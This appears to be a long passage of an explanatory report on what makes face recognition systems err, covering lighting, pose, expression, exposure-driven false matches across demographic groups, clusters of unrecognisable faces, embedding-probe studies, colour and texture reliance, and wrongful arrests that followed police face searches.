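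Hair on the head seems to matter less, at least when it only covers the forehead. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya K.S. and colleagues (2020) used d′ (d-prime) to measure how far apart an ArcFace network keeps genuine and impostor scores. It is the gap between the two average scores divided by their typical spread. Keeping only photos with a clear forehead changed d′ by −0.7 to +4.0 percent, depending on the collection and whether the people were men or women.

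### Glasses, and a ranking of the causes

In *LFD*, Kim, Khan and colleagues (2026) varied expression, glasses, pose and lighting in a single test. They photographed people with lensless cameras, an unusual design that places a patterned mask about two millimetres in front of the sensor and relies on software to reconstruct the picture. They trained a face network on 60 people and tested it on 44 others.

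They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random genuine pair scores higher than a random impostor pair. It is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for guessing.

| What varied | Highest AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | 0.964 (sad) | 0.953 (winking) |
| Sunglasses | 0.937 | – |
| Pose | 0.956 (facing the camera) | 0.904 (profile) |
| Lighting | 0.941 (ceiling, front and right lamps) | 0.830 (one lamp at the far right) |

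A genuine pair scored lower than an impostor pair about 4 percent of the time with faces turned to the camera, 10 percent with profiles, and 17 percent with the far-right lamp. Photos taken outdoors did almost as badly as those lit by that lamp, with an AUC of 0.854. Sunglasses reduced performance slightly more than any of the expressions did, though people wearing them also tilted their heads down to avoid glare, which may have lowered the result. The test probably exaggerates the effect of lighting, because its images depend on a reconstruction that can fail in poor light. Pictures from ordinary cameras don't depend on one, so these figures don't apply to them.

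Older evidence partly supports this. Gross and colleagues tested Eigenfaces, Fisherfaces and a leading commercial program on about 38,000 images. Turning the head more than 30 degrees substantially reduced recognition. Covering part of the face also reduced it, but changes in expression mostly did not.

These results support a rough ranking of how much one large change harms a genuine comparison. Severe lighting or exposure problems come first, although the tests behind this ranking used the hardest pairs or unusual cameras. Profile views and a new or missing beard come next, but the evidence doesn't show which is worse. Sunglasses and large age gaps probably follow, though the only figure for sunglasses comes from the lensless cameras. Ordinary expressions come last. A grimace would rank higher, but none of these studies gives a rejection rate for one.

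The order can change when causes are ranked by the total damage they do in a particular collection, because common changes then count for more. Albiero and colleagues found that keeping only neutral faces raised d′ by 2.8 to 10.6 percent. Keeping only photos in which the head tilted up or down by no more than five degrees raised it by 0.2 to 5.2 percent, according to the more accurate of two pose-measuring tools. Keeping only neutral faces brought the biggest improvement in six of the eight groups, which were the men and women of four collections. Smiles are more common than steep tilts in such photos, so expression can matter more overall even if one smile does less harm than one steep tilt. The result doesn't cover heads turned to the side, and a percentage gain in d′ doesn't mean the same percentage fall in errors.

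### When the photo lacks the information

Some of these rejections would happen even if the network had learned no shortcut. A profile hides half the face, and sunglasses hide the eyes. Over-exposure may turn much of the cheek pure white, removing the shading that showed its shape. Kim, Khan and colleagues attribute the poor results in weak light and in profile to this kind of loss. Training on more photos of other people can improve a network's guesses about a hidden cheek, but it can't recover the missing details of that person's face.

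Comparing several networks on the same photos helps to separate the causes. If a better network recognises the person, the photo must have contained enough information, and the weaker network failed to use it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018) compared networks this way for pose. The networks performed about equally well on two frontal photos but differed considerably when one photo was a profile. The best of them lost only 1.6 percent, about as much as human viewers did. Most of the weaker networks' loss therefore came from failing to use the available information, rather than from half of the face being hidden. The hidden half may explain the 1.6 percent that even the best network lost, though people are not a perfect guide to how much information a photo contains.

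The same reasoning applies to expression and beards. VGG16 ranked the right person first for only half of the disgusted faces, but the ArcFace network did so for 99.3 percent of them, so the faces were still recognisable. On Hadrian, a network trained with the ArcFace method had an error rate of 8.6 percent after training on MS1MV2 and 4.4 percent after training on another collection, Glint360K, so about half of the MS1MV2 network's errors were avoidable. A weaker network's extra errors don't prove that it learned a shortcut, since it may have learned less about faces.

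The Eclipse results remain the hardest to interpret. All 15 networks scored within three percentage points of each other, which could mean that many of the photos had lost too much detail for any network to identify the face. But the networks all had the same basic design and had trained on similar web photos, so they may instead share a weakness. Separate scores for genuine and impostor pairs would help to show whether the networks were rejecting photos of the same person or matching strangers whose photos had similar exposure, but the published accuracy figures combine the two.

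## False acceptances when conditions match

Eclipse's photos come from MORPH, and an earlier study of that collection, *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022), does report genuine and impostor pairs separately. Wu, Albiero and colleagues examined whether photos of two strangers are more likely to match when both are too dark or both are too bright. MORPH suits this question because its photos hardly vary in pose, expression or background.

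The researchers used 127,319 photos of about 26,400 people. For each photo they averaged the brightness of the facial skin on a scale from 0 to 255. They left out the eyes, brows, lips and nose, and all skin below the nose, where a beard could lower the average. They sorted the photos by brightness into five classes: the darkest 5 percent (strongly under-exposed), the next 10 percent (under-exposed), the middle 70 percent, the next 10 percent (over-exposed) and the brightest 5 percent (strongly over-exposed).

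Two programs scored the pairs, an ArcFace network and a commercial product that the researchers could not name under their licence. For each program, the researchers set one threshold at which 1 in 10,000 impostor pairs of Caucasian men would match, and used it for everyone. They paired strangers only within the same sex and ethnic group. The table gives the false match rate (FMR) in percent, with a dash where a class had fewer than a million pairs.

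| Group | Program | Both middle | Both under | Both strongly under | Both over | Both strongly over | One under, one over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian men | ArcFace | 0.0096 | – | – | 0.0121 | 0.0255 | 0.0052 |
| | Commercial | 0.0096 | – | – | 0.0123 | 0.0166 | 0.0019 |
| Caucasian women | ArcFace | 0.0359 | – | – | 0.0550 | 0.1014 | – |
| | Commercial | 0.0528 | – | – | 0.0698 | 0.0921 | – |
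| African-American men | ArcFace | 0.0374 | 0.0440 | 0.0462 | 0.0919 | – | 0.0168 |
| | Commercial | 0.0034 | 0.0046 | 0.0051 | 0.0067 | – | 0.0016 |
| African-American women | ArcFace | 0.3273 | 0.4872 | 0.5188 | – | – | 0.1362 |
| | Commercial | 0.0263 | 0.0339 | 0.0285 | – | – | 0.0129 |

For Caucasian men, ArcFace accepted about one pair of strangers in 10,400 when both photos had medium brightness and one in 3,900 when both were strongly over-exposed. When one photo was dark and the other bright, the rate fell to about one in 19,000. Under-exposure had a similar but weaker effect. When both photos were strongly under-exposed, ArcFace's false-acceptance rate rose by 59 percent for African-American women and 24 percent for African-American men. The commercial program mostly followed the same pattern, although its rate for African-American women dropped back in the darkest class.

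Each photo appears in thousands of pairs, so some of these figures rest on few photos. Judging from the pair counts, the result for dark-and-bright pairs of Caucasian men depends on about 215 under-exposed photos and about 79 false matches by ArcFace. The same result for African-American men is much better supported, with about 9,250 under-exposed photos and almost 2,900 false matches.

The effect is also modest in absolute terms. Matching exposure makes a false acceptance more likely, but even in the worst cell of the table, the program rejected more than 99 percent of strangers.

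Brightness does not explain most of the gap between the groups either. When both photos were in the middle brightness class, ArcFace still falsely accepted African-American women 34 times as often as Caucasian men. Wu and colleagues argue only that image quality explains part of such gaps. They found that both programs' best range for skin brightness was about 160 to 205, which covered 62 percent of the photos of Caucasian men but only 24 percent of the photos of African-American men.

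### Lost detail or matching brightness

Bad exposure might raise the false match rate by erasing the details that distinguish one face from another. Alternatively, the embedding might encode brightness, so that two dark photos of different people get a higher similarity score because both are dark.

Wu and colleagues favour lost detail. They measured how much the brightness of the skin varies within each photo:

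BIM = Σ |Bᵢ − B̄| · P(Bᵢ)

Here Bᵢ is a brightness level, P(Bᵢ) is the share of skin pixels at that level and B̄ is the average brightness of the skin. The BIM ("brightness information metric") is therefore the average distance of skin pixels from the mean brightness. For example, four skin pixels with values 100, 140, 180 and 220 have a mean of 160 and a BIM of 40. If the camera over-exposes them by 80 levels, they become 180, 220, 255 and 255, because no pixel can go above 255. The last two pixels are now identical, and the BIM drops to 27.5.

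In the real photos of Caucasian men, the BIM averaged 23.2 in the darkest class, 34.7 in the middle one and 25.3 in the brightest. It rose and fell in the same way for the other groups, and false matches were generally most common where the BIM was lowest.

However, the BIM measures contrast, not information about identity. Halving every pixel value would halve the BIM but lose very little information, since a program could double the values again. A hard shadow across the cheek would raise the BIM without adding any information about the person.

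The genuine pairs provide a better test. African-American men had the most photos across the full range of brightness, so their score distributions are the most reliable:

| Brightness of the two photos | Impostor scores | Genuine scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both very dark or both very bright | higher | lower |
| One dark, one bright | lower | lower |

Two dark photos of the same man scored lower than two well-exposed ones. If the embedding encoded brightness and the photos had lost no detail, the dark pair should have scored at least as high, which suggests that detail did disappear or that the network could no longer extract it. But lost detail can't easily explain the second row, where strangers matched less than half as often when one photo was dark and the other bright as when both were well exposed. Dark and bright photos both lack detail, which should make strangers easy to confuse.

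The results make most sense if both explanations are partly right. When a photo loses identity detail, the conditions make up a larger share of the two-part embedding. If that share is 0.1 in a well-exposed photo and 0.3 in a badly exposed one, two strangers score 0.1 when both photos are well exposed, 0.3 when both are too dark, and 0 when one is too dark and the other too bright. The study found the same order.

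Skin colour could produce the same pattern of false matches even if the network ignored the lighting. The brightness measure can't distinguish a dim lamp from dark skin, and skin colour helps identify a person. Two men in the darkest class may look alike because they have similar complexions, while men from a dark class and a bright class may differ in complexion.

A man's complexion changes little between his photos, yet when one photo was dark and the other bright, the scores for genuine pairs fell even further than those for impostor pairs. A difference in exposure therefore lowers the score even when the skin is the same. This doesn't prove that matching exposure raises a stranger's score by the same mechanism, but it makes complexion an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

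In one example from the study, the same two strangers scored 0.005 in well-exposed photos and 0.339 when both photos were under-exposed. The researchers picked this pair as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how common such jumps are. Repeating the comparison with thousands of pairs, including dark photos against bright ones of the same strangers, would remove the effect of complexion.

### Faces too damaged to recognise

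Most of the badly exposed MORPH photos still show a recognisable face. Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, studied more severe damage. They damaged a tenth of 10,000 face photos by blurring, shrinking, rotating, distorting or covering the face. They then turned every photo into an embedding and used a program to group similar embeddings.

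The damaged photos gathered in a single cluster, more than a hundred times larger than any other, instead of each landing somewhere between the person it shows and that person's nearest look-alikes. The same thing happened with naturally poor images from WIDERFace, a collection made for testing face detectors, where the cluster mixed blurred, dark, covered and low-resolution faces of different people. Among pictures of ordinary objects, by contrast, blurred ones tend to form one cluster and dark ones another.

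In ten training runs, the embeddings of unrecognisable faces were about as close to each other as those of the same person usually are, and as far from those of clear photos as different people's are from each other. A system will therefore tend to accept photos of two strangers as the same person when both are unrecognisable, and to reject two photos of the same person when only one is. Deng and colleagues note that earlier researchers had reported both errors. This clustering offers a single explanation for them, and perhaps for Grother's observation that a tiny picture can score high against a stranger's.

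This kind of false acceptance can occur without confounding in the training images. Those images included no damaged faces, so the loss did not determine where the embeddings of such faces should go. Deng and colleagues suspect that these embeddings cluster because telling faces apart depends on fine detail, and severe damage moves any face far outside the range of the training images. They found similar clusters in networks that match pictures of whole people or of clothes, tasks that also depend on fine distinctions.

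The mixed cluster seems to conflict with the MORPH results, where a dark photo and a bright one were less likely to match. The amount of damage probably explains the difference. When Deng and colleagues scored the recognisability of MORPH photos, most were far from the cluster, and hardly any fell below the cut-off they used to flag unrecognisable faces. When damage is mild, the embedding may still reflect what kind it is, so two dark photos resemble each other more than a dark and a bright one, but the kind seems to stop mattering once the damage is severe. The researchers didn't test this directly, because their artificial damage didn't include over-exposure.

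Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, found the same cluster in very low-resolution images. Some faces that were hard but not impossible to recognise lay close to it.

Deng and colleagues then measured how much harm the cluster does. They gave each photo a recognisability score of 1 minus the cosine similarity between its embedding and the centre of the cluster. If either photo in a pair scored below 0.6, the system declared a non-match without comparing them. They tested this on single images from IJB-C, a collection of celebrity photos and video frames, at several false match rates.

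| FMR | Genuine pairs rejected, ordinary system | Genuine pairs rejected, with the recognisability rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17.5% | 11.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45.4% | 18.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 69.8% | 38.2% |

Refusing more pairs reduces false rejections because of how testers set the threshold. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, they set it by the ten highest-scoring impostor pairs in every million. If most of those are pairs of unreadable faces, the threshold is higher for everybody. Once the rule removes them, testers can lower the threshold, and many clear genuine pairs that had scored just below the old one now pass.

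The size of the improvement implies that a large share of the highest-scoring impostor pairs involved unrecognisable faces. The improvement is greatest at strict thresholds, where the few highest impostor scores matter most. IJB-C contains many poor video frames, so the effect would be much smaller in a collection of passport photos.

Another of their experiments suggests that much of the problem lies along a single direction in the embedding. They subtracted from each embedding the part pointing toward the centre of the cluster. In a test that averaged several images of each person, this reduced false rejections from 11.4 to 6.4 percent at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The subtraction stops poor images from pulling everyone's average toward the same place, but it can't restore lost detail.

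### A ten-year-old and his mother's phone

A case from November 2017 shows how much enrolment can matter. Attaullah Malik and Sana Sherwani had just set up Face ID on their new iPhones in their bedroom when their ten-year-old son, Ammar, came in, picked up his mother's phone and unlocked it with a glance. According to MacRumors (2017), he could then unlock it consistently. He also unlocked his father's phone once but couldn't repeat it.

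Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, suggested that Sherwani enrol her face again. When she did, her son could no longer unlock the phone. A few hours later she enrolled a third time, indoors at night in the same lighting as the first, and he could unlock it again.

Face ID can also adapt to its owner. If it narrowly rejects a face and the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone takes another capture and adds it to the stored data. A child who knew the passcode could get the phone to accept his face this way. The parents said no one had entered the passcode after a failed attempt, so this probably doesn't explain the case.

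The network in the phone presumably stayed the same throughout, so the case is more about enrolment than training. The boy first unlocked the phone under the same conditions in which she had enrolled, as expected from the two-part embedding. But poor light may also have left the enrolment with too little detail to keep out a close relative in any light.

Family resemblance must have contributed as well. Apple's warning about false matches covers children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. But the father thought the resemblance was too weak to excuse the phone's error. *Mom’s iPhone X Unlocked by 10-Year-Old’s Face* (Korosec, 2017) quotes his objection that his son's face was smaller than his wife's and had a different geometry.

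It is also unclear how the bedroom light could have had this effect. Face ID measures the shape of the face by projecting thousands of dots of infrared light, so an ordinary lamp should affect it less than it affects a normal camera. However, Korosec notes that two reviewers found Face ID inconsistent in bright sunlight, and one suspected interference from the sun's infrared light.

Three enrolments are too few to isolate the cause, because the mother may also have held the phone at a different angle or distance each time. In a proper test, she would enrol several times in each kind of light, and her son would try the phone in both kinds after each enrolment.

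### Wrongful arrests after face searches

In a police search, a false match can send someone to jail. Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over his arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents him. Most of what follows comes from the lawsuit, and no court has tested its claims yet.

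The incident took place in November 2023. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the suit says that the officer who responded didn't take a copy of the security video, but photographed the screen with his phone. It describes the resulting image as low in resolution, with the man's face "partially shadowed and off-axis". (Dillon's lawyer, Nathan Wessler, gave a slightly different account in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026), where he said that police collected a piece of the video the next day and sent that to other agencies.)

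The Jacksonville sheriff's office ran the search. Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas sheriff among defendants in lawsuit over wrongful AI identification* identifies the system as FACES, a database run by the Pinellas County sheriff. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) says that FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and Florida driver's licence photos. The search put Dillon on a list of possible matches, with a score that police took to be a "93% match".

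A score of 93 percent does not mean a 93 percent chance that two photos show the same person, and it doesn't indicate how many other people in the database would score as high. Even at a false match rate of one in a million, a search through 38.5 million images of other people would return about 38 false matches on average.

Investigators then put Dillon's photo in a line-up. A manager at the restaurant picked him out, but she hadn't seen the incident and knew the suspect only as a regular customer. CBS News reports the suit's claim that police never showed the girl any photos.

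The complaint explains why such a line-up adds little to a face search. The software selects a candidate because he resembles the culprit, and police then choose other photos that resemble the candidate. An innocent candidate will usually still look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, so a witness who picks him repeats the software's error. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after face searches, and says more than half involved this kind of line-up.

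Police also had evidence that suggested Dillon was not the suspect. A search of licence-plate records found no sign of his vehicles in the area around the time of the incident. He had told an officer by phone that they had the wrong man, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the suit, the investigator left such facts out of his warrant application. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charge in October.

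None of this shows which features the network used, and Dillon may simply look like the man in the video. The shadow, the angle and the low resolution are all known to make searches less reliable, but here each could have hidden the culprit's features, made the two faces seem more alike than they are, or had little effect.

The case doesn't fit the pattern of matching conditions very well, either. Driver's licence photos and mugshots are mostly frontal and well lit, whereas the phone picture was neither. Such a mismatch should usually lower a stranger's score, based on the findings on exposure and damaged faces. However, a search of tens of millions of images will always rank somebody first. An expert could repeat the search with other frames from the video and check whether the new candidates shared the first picture's shadow or head angle. If Dillon still ranked high when the search used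 a clear frontal frame, real resemblance would be the more likely explanation.

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent almost six months in jail after her arrest in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that Clearview AI's software produced the facial recognition match, and that her suit accuses a Fargo detective of seeking a warrant without checking the match against other evidence. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* says that police reportedly searched with the photo on a fraudulent identity card, so the image was apparently not a poor frame from a security camera, and a clearer one may not have prevented the false match.

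According to the same account, police in neighbouring West Fargo reviewed the match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. If so, two departments had the same output from the same software, and only one pursued an arrest. The suit also alleges that Lipps has a neck tattoo that the woman in the bank's footage lacked. Prosecutors dismissed the charges in December 2025, and Fargo officials acknowledged errors in the investigation in March 2026.

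Courts have begun to address that human decision. In a third case, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud after a face search, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let Vizcay Osorio's suit against the detective go ahead. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also declined for now to grant the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such claims.

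## Lighting and expression inside current networks

A court sees only the photographs and perhaps a score, so we can't tell from the arrests which features a network responded to. Researchers who have the network itself can search its embeddings for information about the lighting, or change the lighting in a photograph and see whether the match decision changes. The two tests can give different results, because an embedding may contain information about the lighting that barely affects the score.

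To search for the information, researchers usually train a linear probe. They leave the network as it is, collect embeddings of photos whose lighting they know, and fit a weighted sum:

prediction = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ + k

Here e₁ to eₙ are the numbers in the embedding, and fitting sets the weights w and the constant k. A positive result might mean "light from the left" and a negative one "light from the right". If the probe also works on new embeddings, they contain the information in a simple form. But the weights are fitted to the probe's task, while cosine similarity always uses the whole embedding, so a successful probe doesn't show that the light affects any match.

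Researchers can test whether a trait such as lighting affects a system's decision by making two versions of a photo that differ only in that trait and comparing both with the same enrolment image. Any difference between the two scores must come from that change.

### What probes find

The best-known probing results come from networks that are now several years old. Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, used two face networks to compute embeddings of 24,502 photos and video frames of 500 people. They fitted linear probes on 18,000 of the images, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 20 times.

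In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018), Hill, Parde and colleagues studied a larger network, trained on 5.7 million photos of 58,020 people. For more control, they rendered laser scans of 140 heads, each from five angles under two kinds of light, even ambient light or a spotlight.

| Images | What the probe had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and video frames | Angle of the head to the side | within 8.1° and 8.6° (two networks) |
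| Photos and video frames | Head level, or tilted up or down | 77.0% and 71.5% correct |
| Photos and video frames | Still photo or video frame | 87.1% and 93.3% correct |
| Rendered heads | Angle of the head to the side | within 6.3° |
| Rendered heads | Ambient light or spotlight | 95.2% correct |

The result for tilt is weaker than it looks because most of the heads were level, so always predicting "level" would be right more than half the time. Parde and colleagues also split the images at random, so the same people appeared in both parts. A probe could therefore get some video labels right by recognising people who appear mostly in video. Hill and colleagues avoided this problem by using every head equally often in each light, so identity gave no clue to the lighting.

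So training on millions of varied photos had not removed information about lighting from the embedding, yet the same network distinguished the 140 heads almost perfectly. On a two-dimensional map of its embeddings, the images grouped by person, then by lighting within each person, and then by angle within each kind of lighting.

Colón, Castillo and O'Toole (2021) reached a similar conclusion about expression in *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*. They also asked whether the expression information carries over to new viewpoints.

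In *Beyond Identity* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues tested a much wider range of attributes, 113 in all, on embeddings from two networks, FaceNet and ArcFace, with different people in the training and test sets. Their probe was a small neural network, which can find more complicated patterns than a weighted sum. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to photos with and without the attribute, so guessing scores 50 percent.

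They called 39 attributes easily predictable, because the probe scored above 90 percent on them. Another 35 passed 90 percent only on the half of the photos where the probe was most confident, and 39 didn't pass it at all. Some results from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, show the range:

| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
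| Lipstick | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Fringe | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| Smile | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Blurred photo | 74.3% | 68.2% |

Hats and glasses score near the top, which is surprising because the networks were trained to recognise people with and without them. Some of the other high scores may be less meaningful. The probe could predict lipstick fairly well from gender alone, since it identified men with over 98 percent accuracy and almost none of the men in CelebA wear lipstick. Many people also keep the same beard or hairstyle for years, so these traits are partly signs of identity.

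Lighting was among the attributes the probe could not predict reliably. On photos from LFW, it detected harsh lighting with 76.0 percent accuracy from FaceNet and 61.3 percent from ArcFace. Accuracy was 95.2 percent for the rendered heads, but the tasks differed greatly. Hill and colleagues had two clearly defined lights and exact labels. For harsh lighting on LFW, Terhörst and colleagues had only 113 positive training examples, and the labels originally came from another program. They stress that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is missing.

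There is less evidence on newer designs. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) found that linear probes could recover an image's viewpoint and the dataset it came from, but the networks it studied identify people by their whole bodies rather than their faces alone. The dataset result resembles Shamir's finding that a program could recognise the photo session from corners of blank background, with no face visible.

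Some developers now build face recognition on CLIP, a general vision-language model that learned to match pictures with captions. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) report that, in a competition, adapting CLIP with computer-generated training images substantially improved its face recognition. Captions often mention a smile, a hat or a sunset, so unadapted CLIP probably encodes such traits. Adaptation may have reduced its reliance on them, but the competition measured accuracy, and the improvement may have come mainly from learning finer facial detail. Probing CLIP for these traits before and after adaptation would help to settle this.

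### How the score can ignore what a probe can read

The two-part embedding from earlier shows how a probe can succeed while the score hardly changes. Suppose the condition's share b is only 0.01 and the embedding has 512 numbers. A probe for left or right light measures the embedding along the direction that best separates the two, and the light moves this reading up or down by √0.01 / √2 ≈ 0.071. If the vectors for different people point in random directions, identity adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1 / √512 ≈ 0.044. The probe is then right about 95 percent of the time.

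The effect on the score is tiny by comparison, and no owner would notice it. The owner's score falls from 1 to 0.99 in new light, and a stranger's score rises by 0.01 on average in matching light.

Even so, a shift that small can matter at a strict threshold. In this model, strangers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.044, and its tail falls off steeply. If one in a million pairs of strangers in different light reaches the threshold, about three in a million pairs in the same light will. Light could therefore have almost no effect when an owner unlocks a phone and still add false matches to a search of millions of photos.

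Measurements on a real network fit this picture fairly well. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020), a linear probe predicted head angle to within 7.35 degrees from the whole embedding, but did no better than chance with 32 randomly chosen numbers from it. On average, viewpoint explained 0.2 percent of the variation in a single number, and the most it explained in any number was 1.8 percent. The first principal components, which capture the most variation, worked best for identifying people, while viewpoint was easiest to recover from a different part of the embedding space.

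*Challenging the Classical View* found a similar separation for expression. As images passed through a network's layers, the features that distinguish people and those that distinguish expressions moved closer to right angles.

A network can also store information in the length of the embedding, which cosine similarity ignores. Parde and colleagues found that the lowest-quality images, such as extreme side views and covered faces, had embeddings near the centre of the space, and that quality increased with distance from the centre.

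A linear probe mostly finds shifts that are the same for everybody, but a change of viewpoint can also move each person's embedding in its own way. Parde and colleagues took 38 people with at least 20 frontal and 20 profile images each and checked, for each person, which of the embedding's 320 numbers differed between the two views. Only 8 numbers differed clearly for George W. Bush, while 55 percent did for the person most affected.

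Shifts shared by everyone can cause false acceptances. When a shift is specific to one person, it mainly lowers that person's scores in genuine comparisons, as expression seemed to do in the tests by Peña and colleagues.

The network was also much better at recognising the seven people whose embeddings changed least with viewpoint. But seven is a small number, and some of them may have been easy to recognise for other reasons. Bono, whose embedding was also very stable, often wears tinted glasses, which may have made him easier to recognise.

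In another experiment, Hill and colleagues blended each head with the average face in steps, making the heads more and more alike. While the faces kept at least 75 percent of their distinctive features, identity affected the scores far more than light or angle did. At 50 percent or less, light and angle visibly affected the scores between different people, and images of different heads began to cluster by condition. Matching light should therefore be most likely to cause a false match when two people already look alike, as relatives often do.

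### Why a network might need to know about the light

Retaining information about lighting and other image conditions could help a network identify faces. A grey patch in a photo may be dark skin in bright light or pale skin in shadow, and a program has to estimate the light to tell which. Parde and colleagues suggest that networks may cope with varied photos because they encode information about both the person and the image, which a later step can separate.

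*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It compares similarity ratings from 864 people with those of six networks that had the same basic design but different training. One network had learned to work out a face's shape and colouring, as well as its expression, its pose and the direction and strength of the light. Another had learned only to name people from the same kind of computer-generated faces, which varied in light, pose and expression.

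On face pairs chosen because the networks disagreed about them, the network that estimated conditions such as lighting matched human judgements better than the one that only identified people. This held for both frontal faces and faces seen from different angles. But on randomly chosen, more realistic computer-generated faces, a network trained to identify people in real photographs matched human judgements best. Participants also rated similarity rather than deciding whether two faces matched, so the study doesn't show that estimating the lighting reduces errors.

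### Removing colour

Colour is a useful test case because it can be removed from a photo without changing the lighting or expression. In *Our Deep CNN Face Matchers Have Developed Achromatopsia*, Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2024) used an ArcFace network to score the similarity of pairs of photos from the MORPH collection, first in colour and then in grey. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.97, and neither was consistently higher. Some pairs with scores near a match threshold could still switch between match and non-match.

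The researchers also trained networks from scratch on about four million web photos, in colour or converted to grey, and tested them on colour photos. With the ArcFace loss, accuracy averaged 97.43 percent after colour training and 97.33 percent after grey training. With another loss, AdaFace, the averages were 97.32 and 97.14 percent. Grey training did slightly worse in most individual comparisons and slightly better in a few.

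Colour still gave no consistent advantage after the researchers removed the grey photos from the colour collection and trained the network again. Those photos were a possible explanation for the earlier result because they might have taught the network to ignore colour. They made up about 6 percent of the images, and 34 percent of the people in the collection had at least one.

A better explanation may be that a person's apparent colour varies so much between photos. Bhatta and colleagues chose four people with very different skin tones and measured the average skin colour in 50 photos of each. The photo closest in colour to a given photo showed the same person only about two thirds of the time, compared with a quarter by guessing. Lighting differences had made colour an unreliable guide to identity, so the networks had little to gain from using it. The researchers note that colour might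 be more useful if a system always took its photos in the same light.

None of this shows that the networks ignore lighting, because a greyscale photo keeps the original's shadows and highlights, which reveal where the lamp stood.

### Swapping shape and texture

Researchers have long known that object-recognition networks rely more on texture than on shape. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes tests with pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always identified the objects by shape, while the networks showed a texture bias of 57 to 83 percent, depending on their design.

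*Shape vs. Texture* (Plesko, Goldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable test of four face recognition models. The researchers generated pairs of artificial people and swapped either the three-dimensional shape of the face or its surface texture. The models tended to give a higher score to a face with the right texture and the wrong shape than to one with the right shape and the wrong texture, which indicates that they relied more on texture. When the researchers covered parts of the faces, decisions based on texture depended most on the area around the eyes, while those based on shape drew on the whole face more evenly.

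A preference for texture is not in itself a shortcut, because eyebrows, moles and the outline of the lips belong to the person. They also stay in place when the light moves, unlike the shading that reveals the shape of a cheek. The result is consistent with the findings on colour, since a grey photo still shows eyebrows and moles as patterns of light and dark. But relying on texture is risky because make-up, a changed hairline or a blurred image can alter these patterns without changing the shape of the face.

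The apparent strength of the preference also depends on the artificial faces used to test it. If the software makes people differ more in texture than in shape, even an unbiased model will respond more to a texture swap than to a shape swap.

*Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception* (Lee, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks tuned on ordinary face photos had almost no success with faces defined only by their geometry, while networks tuned on faces without texture handled textured ones well. Training networks to recognise emotion as well as identity reduced their bias towards texture. Learning about emotion, a nuisance variable in identification, apparently made these networks rely more on the shape of the face.

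### Error rates for 47 attributes

*A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues, 2021) compared error rates between groups of photos instead of changing individual ones. This larger study used 3.3 million photos of more than 9,000 people, with labels for 47 attributes. It tested a FaceNet model and an ArcFace model that had the same architecture and training photos but different loss functions. The table gives the false non-match rate (FNMR) for photos with and without an attribute, at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000.

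| Attribute | FaceNet, with | FaceNet, without | ArcFace, with | ArcFace, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 34.1% | 47.9% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Eyeglasses | 43.2% | 29.2% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| Hat | 55.6% | 30.4% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Fringe | 45.5% | 32.0% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Wavy hair | 41.0% | 34.2% | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Necktie | 19.7% | 41.0% | 3.8% | 8.5% |

Most of the 47 attributes clearly affected the performance of both FaceNet and ArcFace. Hats nearly doubled false rejections. Wavy hair was associated with more errors for FaceNet but fewer for ArcFace, so the training loss seems to affect which traits cause errors.

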